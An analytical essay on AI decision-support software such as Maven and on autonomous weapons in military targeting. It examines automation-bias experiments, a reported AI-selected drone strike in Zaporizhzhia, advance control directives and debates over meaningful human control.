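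It is harder to say how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before the software existed. Yet Cooper called the opening attack nearly double the scale of the one on Iraq in 2003. If so, the United States had managed more than half that scale without Maven, and the software's main contribution was probably to save labour. Rudaw reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said it took 50 to 100 analysts six months to prepare a thousand sites in 2003. That is roughly 6 to 13 working days of one analyst's time per site. Sankar has an interest in making the old method look slow, but even a much lower figure would be a lot of work to save.

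Other claims about speed deserve similar caution. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models another five times. That fiftyfold increase matches a Washington Post report, relayed by Rudaw, that Maven went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. The two accounts may agree because they come from the same people. Their figures also count the targets that the software processed and don't measure how many were correct.

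### Approved targets that move

Stored files also make deliberate and dynamic targeting harder to distinguish. RUSI reports that Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using databases with AI that tracks and updates thousands of them. Hart wants NATO to have a system that switches easily between planned strikes and immediate responses. With such a system, staff could prepare a target months in advance, as in deliberate targeting, and receive its location minutes before the strike, as in dynamic targeting.

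When software updates a target after a commander has approved it, it can be hard to know what the approval still covers. Suppose a commander approves a strike on an air-defence vehicle in an empty field on Monday, when the staff expect no civilian casualties. On Thursday the software links a new radar signal to the vehicle, changes its coordinates to a spot beside a clinic and moves it to the top of the target list. The screen still shows an approved target, but nobody has confirmed that the signal comes from that vehicle or estimated the harm a bomb would cause at the new location.

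A force can prevent this by deciding in advance which changes cancel an approval, such as a new location or an identification that only the software has made. After such a change, the vehicle would have to go through the fix and target steps again. Rapid updates could also make planned strikes safer. If a new image showed a playground inside a supposed military compound, the software could suspend the approval at once and send the file back to an analyst, provided the people who commissioned it had asked for that function.

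### Do people believe the machine too readily?

Automation bias occurs when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, sometimes even when other evidence contradicts it. They may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an error of omission).

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as dangerous. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as a case of a crew rejecting correct output from the ship's combat system. The Navy's inquiry found that the system's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

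Kahn and colleagues measured both tendencies in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In each of ten rounds, cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI program then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with a university education, who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a survey in nine countries.

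In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. Looking only at wrong AI advice, and adjusting for factors such as age, skill and knowledge of AI, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether a human or a program, was described as well tested rather than still in testing.

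The paper reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have included rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change the answer. They counted 516 rounds, which is close to the expected total for all easy rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524.

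The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, though the study cannot show that training caused it. Three years passed between the two surveys, and people who choose West Point may differ from other students in ways the researchers did not measure. Horowitz, who co-wrote the study, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

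In a larger experiment with a more realistic task, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract of their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. More detailed information removed the difference. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects.

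This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they examine proposals carefully. If they approved 90 per cent of strikes proposed by officers and 80 per cent of those proposed by software, they would show aversion to the software but still approve most of its proposals, possibly including most of the bad ones. Approving more strikes when given more detail is clearly an improvement only if the additional strikes are ones they ought to approve.

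Two other experiments had contrasting results. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 short films each. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot a person approaching friendly troops with what might be a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some films carried labels that imitated AI software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the cadets' decisions, although a study of 81 people could miss a modest effect. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found that participants who had to tell enemies from civilians usually reversed their decision when a robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random.

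The difference may lie in how well people could see for themselves. The Australian cadets watched the person on screen and seem to have trusted their own eyes, whereas Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made their participants uncertain. If this explanation is right, the risk of automation bias is greatest in a headquarters where staff have to judge a target from data they cannot check independently. Training may not remove that risk, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as airline pilots.

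All four experiments tested individual decisions rather than those of a complete targeting team, in which analysts, a legal adviser and a commander could correct one another or repeat the same mistake. The Israeli participants were military personnel, but most of the others were cadets or civilians. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers at two American war colleges, but studied what shaped their trust in AI, not whether they caught its errors.

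The experiments also differ from real work in how often the machine is wrong. Kahn and colleagues gave wrong advice about half the time, and a force would be unlikely to buy a system that unreliable. They cite earlier research which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently very accurate, because they stop checking. In an invented example, an older system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better system makes only 20 errors in 1,000 proposals, but reviewers have learned to trust it and catch only 4, so 16 get through. The software's errors have fallen by 80%, but mistaken strikes have fallen by only 20%. If the force uses the time saved to process 10,000 proposals, 160 errors get through at the same rates.

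### More checking or faster approval?

The best argument for this software is that people were already failing to examine the available information. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded video that nobody watched. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software reversed that proportion, the same analysts could compare more sources, look for civilians near the target and question old files. A shared map should also make it easier to see where friendly troops are.

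The savings in staff appear to be large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Hart expects NATO could handle more than ten times as many targets without more targeting officers. These are claims about output, and the exercises did not involve a real enemy who hides and deceives. Saving labour also does not guarantee better review, because a commander can use the time to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. The armed forces that buy this software mostly say they want more targets and more speed.

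A person's approval can then become a formality. An officer may have the authority to reject a proposal but lack the time, the underlying data or a reason to suspect a problem. The record would still accurately show that a human approved every strike. Twenty people also have fewer opportunities to disagree than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were probably just moving data around, but some would have looked at a picture and noticed something odd.

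Shared data creates a related danger. At Belgrade, several reviewers consulted databases with the same error. If analysts, lawyers and commanders all work from one Maven map, one wrong label can mislead them all, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation. Separate systems had their own faults, including errors people made when copying data by hand. A force can keep the common map and still require one reviewer to start from a different source, but this takes time.

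RUSI's August 2026 paper examines this conflict between speed and checking. The core team of the Digital Targeting Web had adopted the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI replies that safeguards are additional steps and can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object. This is right about checks made while a target is waiting, but less convincing about checks done beforehand, because a commander who settles the criteria for striking launchers in advance makes the later decision faster without removing the legal judgement. The British principle is reasonable if it means doing such work early, but dangerous if it gives staff a reason to drop slow checks.

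Some of the practitioners RUSI interviewed wanted fewer checks. They argued that Britain's enemies do not feel bound by the same rules, so slowing down for legal and ethical safeguards would put their own forces at unacceptable risk. Delay can get soldiers killed, but an enemy's violations do not release a state from its own obligations. Checks also protect the force. RUSI points out that an enemy can broadcast false radio and radar signals, which could lead an automated system to waste scarce sensors and ammunition on targets that do not exist.

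RUSI also doubts that more strikes make a better campaign. It found some evidence from Ukraine that hunting for drone crews can divert surveillance from supply depots whose loss would hurt the enemy more. It observes that neither the war in Gaza nor the one against Iran could yet be called a strategic victory, despite the scale of the targeting. Four defence and technology companies funded the research, which makes its scepticism about the benefits of decision-support software more notable.

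The software's effect on civilians is difficult to isolate. RUSI says that American and Israeli strikes on Iran killed more than 2,000 civilians, and that software appears to have enabled the campaign's speed and scale. But the Pentagon had also cut the offices that work to protect civilians, and without those cuts the same software might have done less harm. Some scholars conclude from the Gaza war that a force's rules and its tolerance of civilian deaths matter more than its tools. Others say the systems themselves pose risks that better rules would not remove.

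Shereshevsky argues that decision-support software could let a force cause far more destruction without breaking any rule, even if every target were correct. The law of war permits attacks on military objectives but does not require a force to attack them all, and until now a shortage of identified targets has helped limit destruction. In his illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 in a day, more than 180 times the rate. One response he discusses is to presume that a strike planned with such software is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed limit. He acknowledges that this might encourage defenders to place more forces among civilians. He also leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, since they might attack as many targets as their human analysts could find.

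## What is left for people to decide when a weapon selects its target after launch?

Staff who work with Maven still approve each target, however briefly they look at it, but nobody approves the particular object that an autonomous weapon strikes. The user sets a target profile, an area and a length of time. Within those limits, the weapon's sensors and software determine what it strikes, when and where.

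### The gap between decision and effect

Any weapon that works at a distance leaves some time between the last human decision and the impact. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, illustrates this with an archer. An expert senses the changing wind and shoots during a lull, but cannot correct for a gust once the arrow is in the air. The archer's control depends on how long the arrow flies and what might change in that time. If the arrow had stabilisers that returned it to its programmed path, it would no longer depend only on the archer's aim but would still follow the archer's intention. Devitt compares this to a Tomahawk missile, which keeps to a target a person has selected.

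The gap also depends on how much the person has left undecided. When the F-16 pilot releases a bomb, it may be days since anyone last looked at the compound, but people chose that specific compound. A commander who activates a searching weapon may have studied fresh images of the area ten minutes earlier, but has not chosen a particular vehicle in it. The weapon's sensors then supply current information, but no person uses it to examine what the weapon attacks.

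After a weapon is activated, civilians may enter the area, or a soldier may surrender and so gain protection from attack. People also lose a chance to show restraint. Paul Scharre, author of *Army of None*, recalls a young Afghan goat-herder who circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her. Devitt observes that an autonomous weapon might have targeted her, perhaps lawfully. If its target profile had covered anyone who reported the team's position, nobody could have made an exception for a child.

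### A guided bomb, a loitering munition and a weapon that searches

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the missile launcher that hides in the tunnel, and can use any of three weapons.

One type of guided bomb flies to fixed coordinates. To strike a launcher, staff find its position, and the bomb goes there whether or not the launcher has moved.

The second is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and attacks by flying into its target. In this version, an operator watches the video and confirms the launcher before the attack. Software may then steer the munition over the last stretch. Earlier AI-equipped drones in Ukraine worked this way, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of New York Times reporting.

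The third weapon searches the area alone and attacks whatever matches its profile. Russia's V2U drone may be an example. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no communication parts that would let an operator control it, but enough computing power to recognise objects. The report also describes drones that appeared to select targets independently in battle. According to Antena 3, some V2U tests involved only the last stretch of the flight, so the model alone is not enough to tell how much a person decided on a given mission.

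| | Guided bomb sent to coordinates | Loitering munition with confirmation | Weapon that searches alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last human decision about the target | Before release: this place | During the flight: this object | At activation: this type of object, in this area, for this long |
| What remains open | Whether the scene changes while the bomb falls | Whether the scene changes in the final seconds | Which object the weapon attacks, where and when |
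| What staff can estimate about civilians | Harm around one aim point | Harm around the object on the screen | Likely harm across the whole area |
| Closest method of targeting | Deliberate | Dynamic | Some features of both |

Weapon types correspond only loosely to targeting methods, since crews also drop guided bombs on targets that appear at short notice. A weapon that searches for its target alone is the hardest to match to either method. People make all their decisions before the mission, as in deliberate targeting, but they have no file on the object that the weapon will attack. That object turns up during the mission, as in dynamic targeting, but no analyst identifies it in the fix step and no officer approves the strike in the target step.

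A closer parallel is a commander letting a crew strike without further permission if stated criteria are met. But the crew may notice something the commander never mentioned, such as a family at a farm beside the launcher they are targeting. Software can take the family into account only if engineers have given it a way to detect people and a rule for what to do when it detects them.

If only one object in the area can match the weapon's target profile, using the weapon is almost the same as deliberate targeting. For example, if a known enemy warship is alone in a stretch of sea and the weapon responds only to ships of that size, the commander has in effect chosen that ship. The commander has less say over which object is hit when the area is wider or objects that fit the profile are more common.

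### Limits in place of a later decision

Nobody will examine the target before the attack, so the people who activate the weapon have to set limits that make a bad choice of target unlikely. Each limit replaces a judgment that someone could otherwise have made at the time of the attack.

| Limit | Question it replaces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Is this object a military objective? | Civilian objects share the profile, or the object's status depends on how people use it |
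| Area | What is near the object? | The area contains a road or house that planners overlooked |
| Duration | Is our information still correct? | Conditions change sooner than planners expected |
| Number of engagements | Is another attack still worth the harm? | The first attack is already a mistake |
| No civilians present | Would this attack harm civilians excessively? | Civilians arrive after the last check |

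Limiting a weapon to certain types of target works best when what its sensor detects is closely tied to a military function. An air-defence radar's signals are a fairly reliable sign of its function. A lorry's shape reveals little about its use, because the same model may carry shells one day and flour the next. People are harder still to classify, since a wounded soldier who can no longer fight may look much the same on camera as one who has taken cover.

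The limits also depend on one another. Staff can check for civilians only in an area small enough to observe, and the results soon go out of date. The number of engagements matters for proportionality because the military advantage can change from one attack to the next. Destroying an enemy's only launcher may justify a risk to civilians that destroying the tenth of ten abandoned launchers would not. A commander who authorises ten attacks at once has to judge all of them before seeing the results of any.

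### An invented example: the same search for 15 minutes and for two hours

The numbers in this example are invented. A weapon searches 4 square kilometres around the tunnel for launchers. On average it comes across 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, or two an hour across the whole area. It has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly engaging each one.

The expected number of errors is the rate of vehicles multiplied by the area, the time and the chance of error. For 15 minutes, this is 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.025. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement is 1 − exp(−expected errors), where exp(−expected errors) is the chance that no error occurs.

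| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles expected | Errors expected | Chance of at least one wrongful engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 km² | 15 minutes | 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 4 km² | 1 hour | 2 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 4 km² | 2 hours | 4 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 km² | 2 hours | 1 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- Traffic is steady, and vehicles appear independently of one another.
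- The software assesses each vehicle once, and an error on one does not make an error on the next more likely.
- The weapon searches for the whole period, without a real launcher ending the search early.
- Nobody supervises the weapon or stops an attack.

It also counts only vehicles that the software mistakes for launchers. It leaves out the family who would die beside a real one.

The commander controls only some of these numbers. Engineers and testers determine, or at least measure, the 5 per cent, and intelligence staff estimate the traffic. If the estimate comes from a quiet weekday and the weapon flies on market day, with ten times as many vehicles, the chance of a wrongful engagement in two hours rises from 18 to 86 per cent. The commander can offset heavier traffic by shortening the search, but only if somebody reports it to them.

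The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose the software makes no mistakes on 19 days out of 20, but on the twentieth, in fog, it mistakes every vehicle for a launcher. The average error rate is still 5 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful engagement in a two-hour search on a random day falls to about 5 per cent, but in fog a system with enough ammunition would attack four civilian vehicles on average. Limiting it to one engagement would prevent three of those four attacks. The limit hardly helps when errors are independent, because the first error is usually the only one.

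Small risks on individual missions can also add up. If a force runs 50 separate searches of 15 minutes under the original assumptions, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 71 per cent. A commander who approves the searches one at a time sees only a 2.5 per cent risk each time, so someone more senior needs to look at the total.

### What supervision and abort can add

A supervisor with a live picture, enough time and a working abort command can restore some of the missing judgement. If the supervisor stopped half of the wrongful engagements in the example, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in two hours would fall from 18 to 9.5 per cent, the same as if the search were halved. The supervisor could also notice the family at the farm, which a shorter search would not ensure.

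Supervision is hard to sustain. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) points out that people lose track when many systems operate at once, when events move too fast to follow, and when almost nothing happens for hours. People who feel out of their depth may also avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, for fear of blame. Devitt suggests adjusting the pace of the information instead of expecting a person to watch every second. The Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel in Australia, condenses long uneventful stretches and draws attention to changes. A person takes over by remote control when the vessel needs human oversight, for example to avoid a collision. A weapon could similarly search alone and call an operator when it detects a possible launcher, but it would then be a loitering munition that needs a person to confirm the target.

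Both arrangements need a radio link, which jamming can break. This is one of the main reasons for building weapons that work without one. Supervision is therefore least reliable when forces most want autonomy. In the 2021 chapter, Devitt imagines a drone that normally combines its own image recognition with an operator's judgement and outside intelligence. If it lost contact and had only its camera left, it might have to withdraw, because one source would not be enough to justify an attack.

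Software can also abort an attack without a link. Devitt asks whether it would be moral for a projectile to abort its attack or change course because a child had walked into the targeted building, and suggests that preventing the harm seems just. Antena 3 cites experts who argue that states should eventually require AI in weapons, since an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit.

This is a good argument for letting software stop an attack that people have ordered, but a weaker one for letting it choose the target. If software wrongly calls off a strike, the force loses an opportunity and may lose soldiers if the launcher then fires. If it wrongly starts one, it kills people nobody had decided to attack. Letting software change a weapon's course falls somewhere between the two. Devitt also considers a weapon that compares the likely harm at two corners of a building and strikes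 the corner where less harm is likely. People have still chosen the building in that case, but if the weapon could divert to another building, they would need to have examined that one too.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. They were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. In August the New York Times reported that the drone had used an experimental AI system to select its target.

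According to the investigation, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, its software reportedly selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise in training. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the target.

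The evidence comes from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their main findings:

- The drones, of a type called Molniya, carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones.
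- The computer's memory was not encrypted. Experts said it held images of the terrain for navigation, and code that showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

A missing antenna is weak evidence that a drone selects its own targets, because a drone can also follow a programmed route without one. Antena 3 relays the reply that a drone on a programmed route would not need an Nvidia computer, but the terrain images show that the computer also helped the drone navigate. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its product, but this does not show what the software did. The code is the strongest evidence, but the press accounts rely on Ukrainian experts' descriptions of it.

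The capabilities of this type of drone are also better established than what the fatal drone did. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters wreckage from two drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Antena 3 says the unencrypted computer came from the Zaporizhzhia attack, while The Insider says that experts found the computers in other Russian drones. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting. Other reports, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), relay the same investigation and so do not corroborate it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. The published evidence makes it probable, but does not prove, that the drone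 selected its target autonomously.

Even if the account is right, people made the most important decisions when they chose to attack a petrol station and trained the software to attack propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone as a preprogrammed instrument that its makers had trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. If the station served no military purpose, the attack would have been just as unlawful with an operator picking out the tank on a screen. The operators had limited the attack to a narrow area and a narrow type of target. Such limits are supposed to substitute for human judgement after launch, but they protect civilians only when the people who set them are trying to protect civilians.

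Ukraine has tested autonomous targeting too. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that drones in Russian-occupied Crimea had selected fuel depots and military equipment as targets and had killed no civilians. His statement, like the Ukrainian findings about Russian drones, comes from a party to the war.

### Orders written in advance

If people cannot decide at the moment of attack, they could at least decide carefully beforehand and write down their decisions. Devitt calls such a document an advance control directive. It is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

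A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the system through many simulated situations, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so they could follow each decision. They would then use the results to set the conditions under which the system may act. During the mission, the system's software would compare sensor data with the situations in the directive and carry out only the actions authorised for them. It would keep a record for the commander to review once contact resumed, which the team could use to improve the next directive.

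Devitt suggests that the directive include the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may perform, the legal obligations and the commander's tolerance of risk. The directive would also separate functions the manufacturer is responsible for from behaviour the commander authorised. For the tunnel, a hypothetical directive might allow one attack on a vehicle that matches the launcher profile, within 4 square kilometres, for 15 minutes and in clear weather. The weapon would have to return in fog or if the software detected people nearby.

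A directive needs more detail than an order to a human subordinate, who can interpret the order and depart from it when necessary. The commander who signs the directive must also understand what it authorises. A patient's consent may be invalid if doctors withheld important facts, and Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible in the same way. Devitt claims only that a weapon whose use is justified ought to have such a directive, not that any particular autonomous weapon is justified. The less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic defences against cyberattacks.

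The main objection is that no order can foresee every circumstance. Devitt quotes two Prussian military thinkers: Clausewitz, who held that no model of war can support a commander at all times, and Moltke, who wrote that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. A detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British at Goose Green, in the Falklands War of 1982. Orders can also omit situations unrelated to fighting. For example, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission might pass a ship in distress, and its directive would need to specify whether the vessel should help and reveal its position.

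Experience in medicine strengthens the objection. Devitt cites extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and prior conversations cannot cover every combination of illness and treatment. A doctor or relative at the bedside can still interpret a patient's directive, but nobody can do the same for a weapon that has lost contact.

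Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that it will not depart from the authorised actions. A directive could also forbid an attack in any situation it does not describe. People would then not have to foresee everything, but the software would have to detect when a situation was unfamiliar. It may fail to do so. In Devitt's own example, a sensor reports with 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only put up cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, so a high score gives the software no sign that the scene is unusual.

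A default of not attacking works for surprises the weapon can detect, such as fog or a lost link. It does not help when a plumber's truck full of pipes matches the profile of a launcher. A directive is therefore easier to defend for a torpedo in an area of sea that other ships have left than for a drone over a town, where many more surprises can look ordinary to a sensor.

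## Does control lie with the operator or with the whole organisation?

An advance directive rests on the idea that decisions people made before a mission still count as human control when the weapon strikes. Governments and campaigners disagree about this, even though most want "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase became prominent after 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 began calling for such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, attribute the phrase's success partly to its ambiguity, which can help governments with different positions find common ground.

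Governments still do not agree on what "meaningful human control" means. The Dutch government said, in reply to a 2021 report by its advisers, that there was no consensus on what the term meant, or even on whether to use it. Others prefer "sufficient human control", "human judgement" or "responsible governance". The choice of words matters less than who has to exercise control and what exactly they have to control.

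### The argument for distributed control

Ekelhof holds that many people share control over force, each at a different stage. Her argument has three steps:

1. Many people make the critical decisions, and they make them at different times. Staff may approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use, so at no single moment does somebody decide everything.
2. On routine missions, even with crewed aircraft, the operator may be unable to check the target. Her example is the F-16 pilot above the clouds.
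3. It is therefore probably a mistake to ask whether the operator has meaningful control. A better question is how the armed force as an organisation can ensure control over its critical targeting decisions, or why it cannot.

The pilot is a difficult case for the view that control lies with the operator. Article 36 has argued that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. If that describes the pilot, a treaty requiring substantive control by every operator could prohibit a type of strike that armed forces consider routine. The pilot arguably does make an informed decision, because he or she expects a particular effect on a known target, but the pilot knows the target only through other people's work. Ekelhof does not choose between these readings, because other people made the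 important decisions in either case.

Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, maintains that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. She does not want to abandon the phrase, which could still mark the threshold of acceptable conduct. She worries that diplomats who misunderstand targeting could write rules that weaken existing law.

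Research on past operations gives her some support. CNA (2018), a study from an American research organisation, concluded from recent battlefield experience that focusing narrowly on the pull of the trigger would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended a "safety net" of good practice in targeting, policy and testing.

Ekelhof had unusual access for a civilian. She interviewed or talked with more than 50 practitioners, including operators, planners, intelligence officers, weapons specialists, commanders and legal advisers, and she attended targeting courses, exercises and wargames.

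This is good evidence of how practitioners understand the process, but weaker evidence of how it works under pressure. Most of the doctrine she used is Western, she observed exercises rather than live strikes, and practitioners may describe their own procedures at their best. The F-16 example shows that a routine mission can leave the operator with almost nothing to verify, but not how common such missions are.

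### The Dutch "wider loop"

The Netherlands turned a similar idea into government policy. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) was written by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on international affairs and the CAVV on international law. They considered meaningful human control essential, and pointed out that people play a crucial role in the decisions that precede the use of an autonomous weapon. Under their working definition, people decide to use the weapon, it then selects and attacks targets with preprogrammed characteristics, and nobody can stop the attack.

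In March 2016 the Dutch government replied that people were in the "wider loop" of decision-making even for such a weapon, because they programmed the characteristics of its targets and decided whether to deploy it. GroenLinks, a green opposition party, objected that the government should insist on at least a person "on the loop", who can stop an attack. The government answered that it considered autonomous weapons to be under meaningful human control if armed forces used them responsibly, but that it rejected "fully autonomous" weapons, which were not under human control. In 2021 the government still held that people must always be in the wider loop. That December its advisers recommended banning fully autonomous weapons and regulating semi-autonomous ones.

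Roorda (2015) similarly argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* that a state could lawfully use such weapons in many situations if it followed steps like NATO's and if people kept making the critical decisions about when and how to use them.

Ekelhof's thesis describes where people exercise control, whereas the Dutch government claimed that control before launch can be sufficient. Someone can accept her description and reject the government's policy, because having twelve people work on a strike does not prove that any of them could have prevented a mistake.

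### Is accepted practice a good standard?

The F-16 example is persuasive partly because nobody regards the mission as scandalous. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, gives reasons to distrust such acceptance. She studied air-defence systems, loitering munitions and decision-support software, and argues that their design and use over decades have lowered the standard of human control that states treat as appropriate, without anyone deciding to lower it.

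Bode's oldest case is air defence. Engineers automated these systems from the 1960s because people reacted too slowly to low-flying missiles, and 89 states now operate them. Automation left operators with little to do for long periods, then a few seconds to make a difficult decision, and they might not fully understand the system. Bode identifies such problems as factors in five disasters, including the USS Vincennes's attack on an airliner and the shooting down of friendly aircraft by Patriot systems in 2003. Her newer case is loitering munitions for use against people. The models she examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach targets 5 to 50 kilometres away, so operators may not know at launch where they will strike.

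Ekelhof can reply that describing a practice does not mean approving of it, and that reformers need to know where people make decisions before they can correct those decisions. If the pilot cannot see the compound, a satellite image from the same afternoon might help more than a better view from the cockpit. But given Bode's objection, a manufacturer cannot establish that a new weapon is acceptable merely by showing that its user knows as much as the F-16 pilot did.

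### Does approval last until the attack?

Amoroso, a lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher, belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons. They accept that the wider loop may have some value in deliberate targeting, where planners know that an objective exists and can map it, but they consider it largely unhelpful for dynamic targeting. Once a weapon is searching without a link, the state still has a duty of care towards civilians in the area, but none of its agents can act on it. They also quote the ICRC's 2019 view that control in the wider loop does not adequately capture what humanitarian law requires.

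They want human control to prevent a malfunction from becoming an unlawful attack, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about life and property. They think no single level of control suits every weapon, so they adapt a scale by the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and specify the circumstances in which each level applies.

| Level | What the person does | When they might allow it |
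|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that software has selected | For planned targets, or in places such as the high seas where a person confirms that no civilians are present |
| 4 | Supervises the weapon and can stop it | For defending occupied sites and vehicles, for example against incoming missiles |
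| 5 | Sets the mission's goals and takes no further part | Never |

States would have to agree on each exception to the default. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, learning or operating in a swarm, would raise the required level of human control again.

The exception for planned targets supports much of Ekelhof's argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini allow less control there because people have already made the targeting decision, and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. The F-16 pilot could not confirm this through the rain and cloud. A drone crew below the clouds or an analyst with a fresh radar image might be able to, if they could still reach the pilot. Distributed control can therefore meet the objection if at least one of the people involved checks the target late enough. But a warning cannot reach a weapon that has lost its communications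 link, however many people prepared the mission.

### One attack or many

Article 36 demands control over individual attacks, but that control need not lie with the operator. The commander who approved the F-16's mission chose the compound and the weapon, so the strike could satisfy the demand even though the pilot saw nothing. By contrast, a commander who sends out a weapon to attack up to ten vehicles of a certain type has not decided on any particular vehicle. Ekelhof may therefore be right that people other than the operator can exercise control, and Article 36 may also be right that they must control each attack.

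The effect of this requirement depends on what counts as one attack, and military lawyers may treat a coordinated operation against several objects as a single attack. If a two-hour search over a whole district counted as one attack, a single approval would cover everything the weapon hit, and the requirement would rule out very little. Its supporters therefore have to limit how large a single attack can be.

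### When nobody has the full picture

Dividing the work can also leave nobody able to judge the whole strike. Suppose four specialists each answer one question about a target: whether the location is right, whether the site matches its description in the file, whether civilians are nearby, and whether anything has changed. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Each specialist can truthfully report being 90 per cent sure, but unless somebody combines the answers, nobody will know that about one strike in three would rest on at least one wrong answer.

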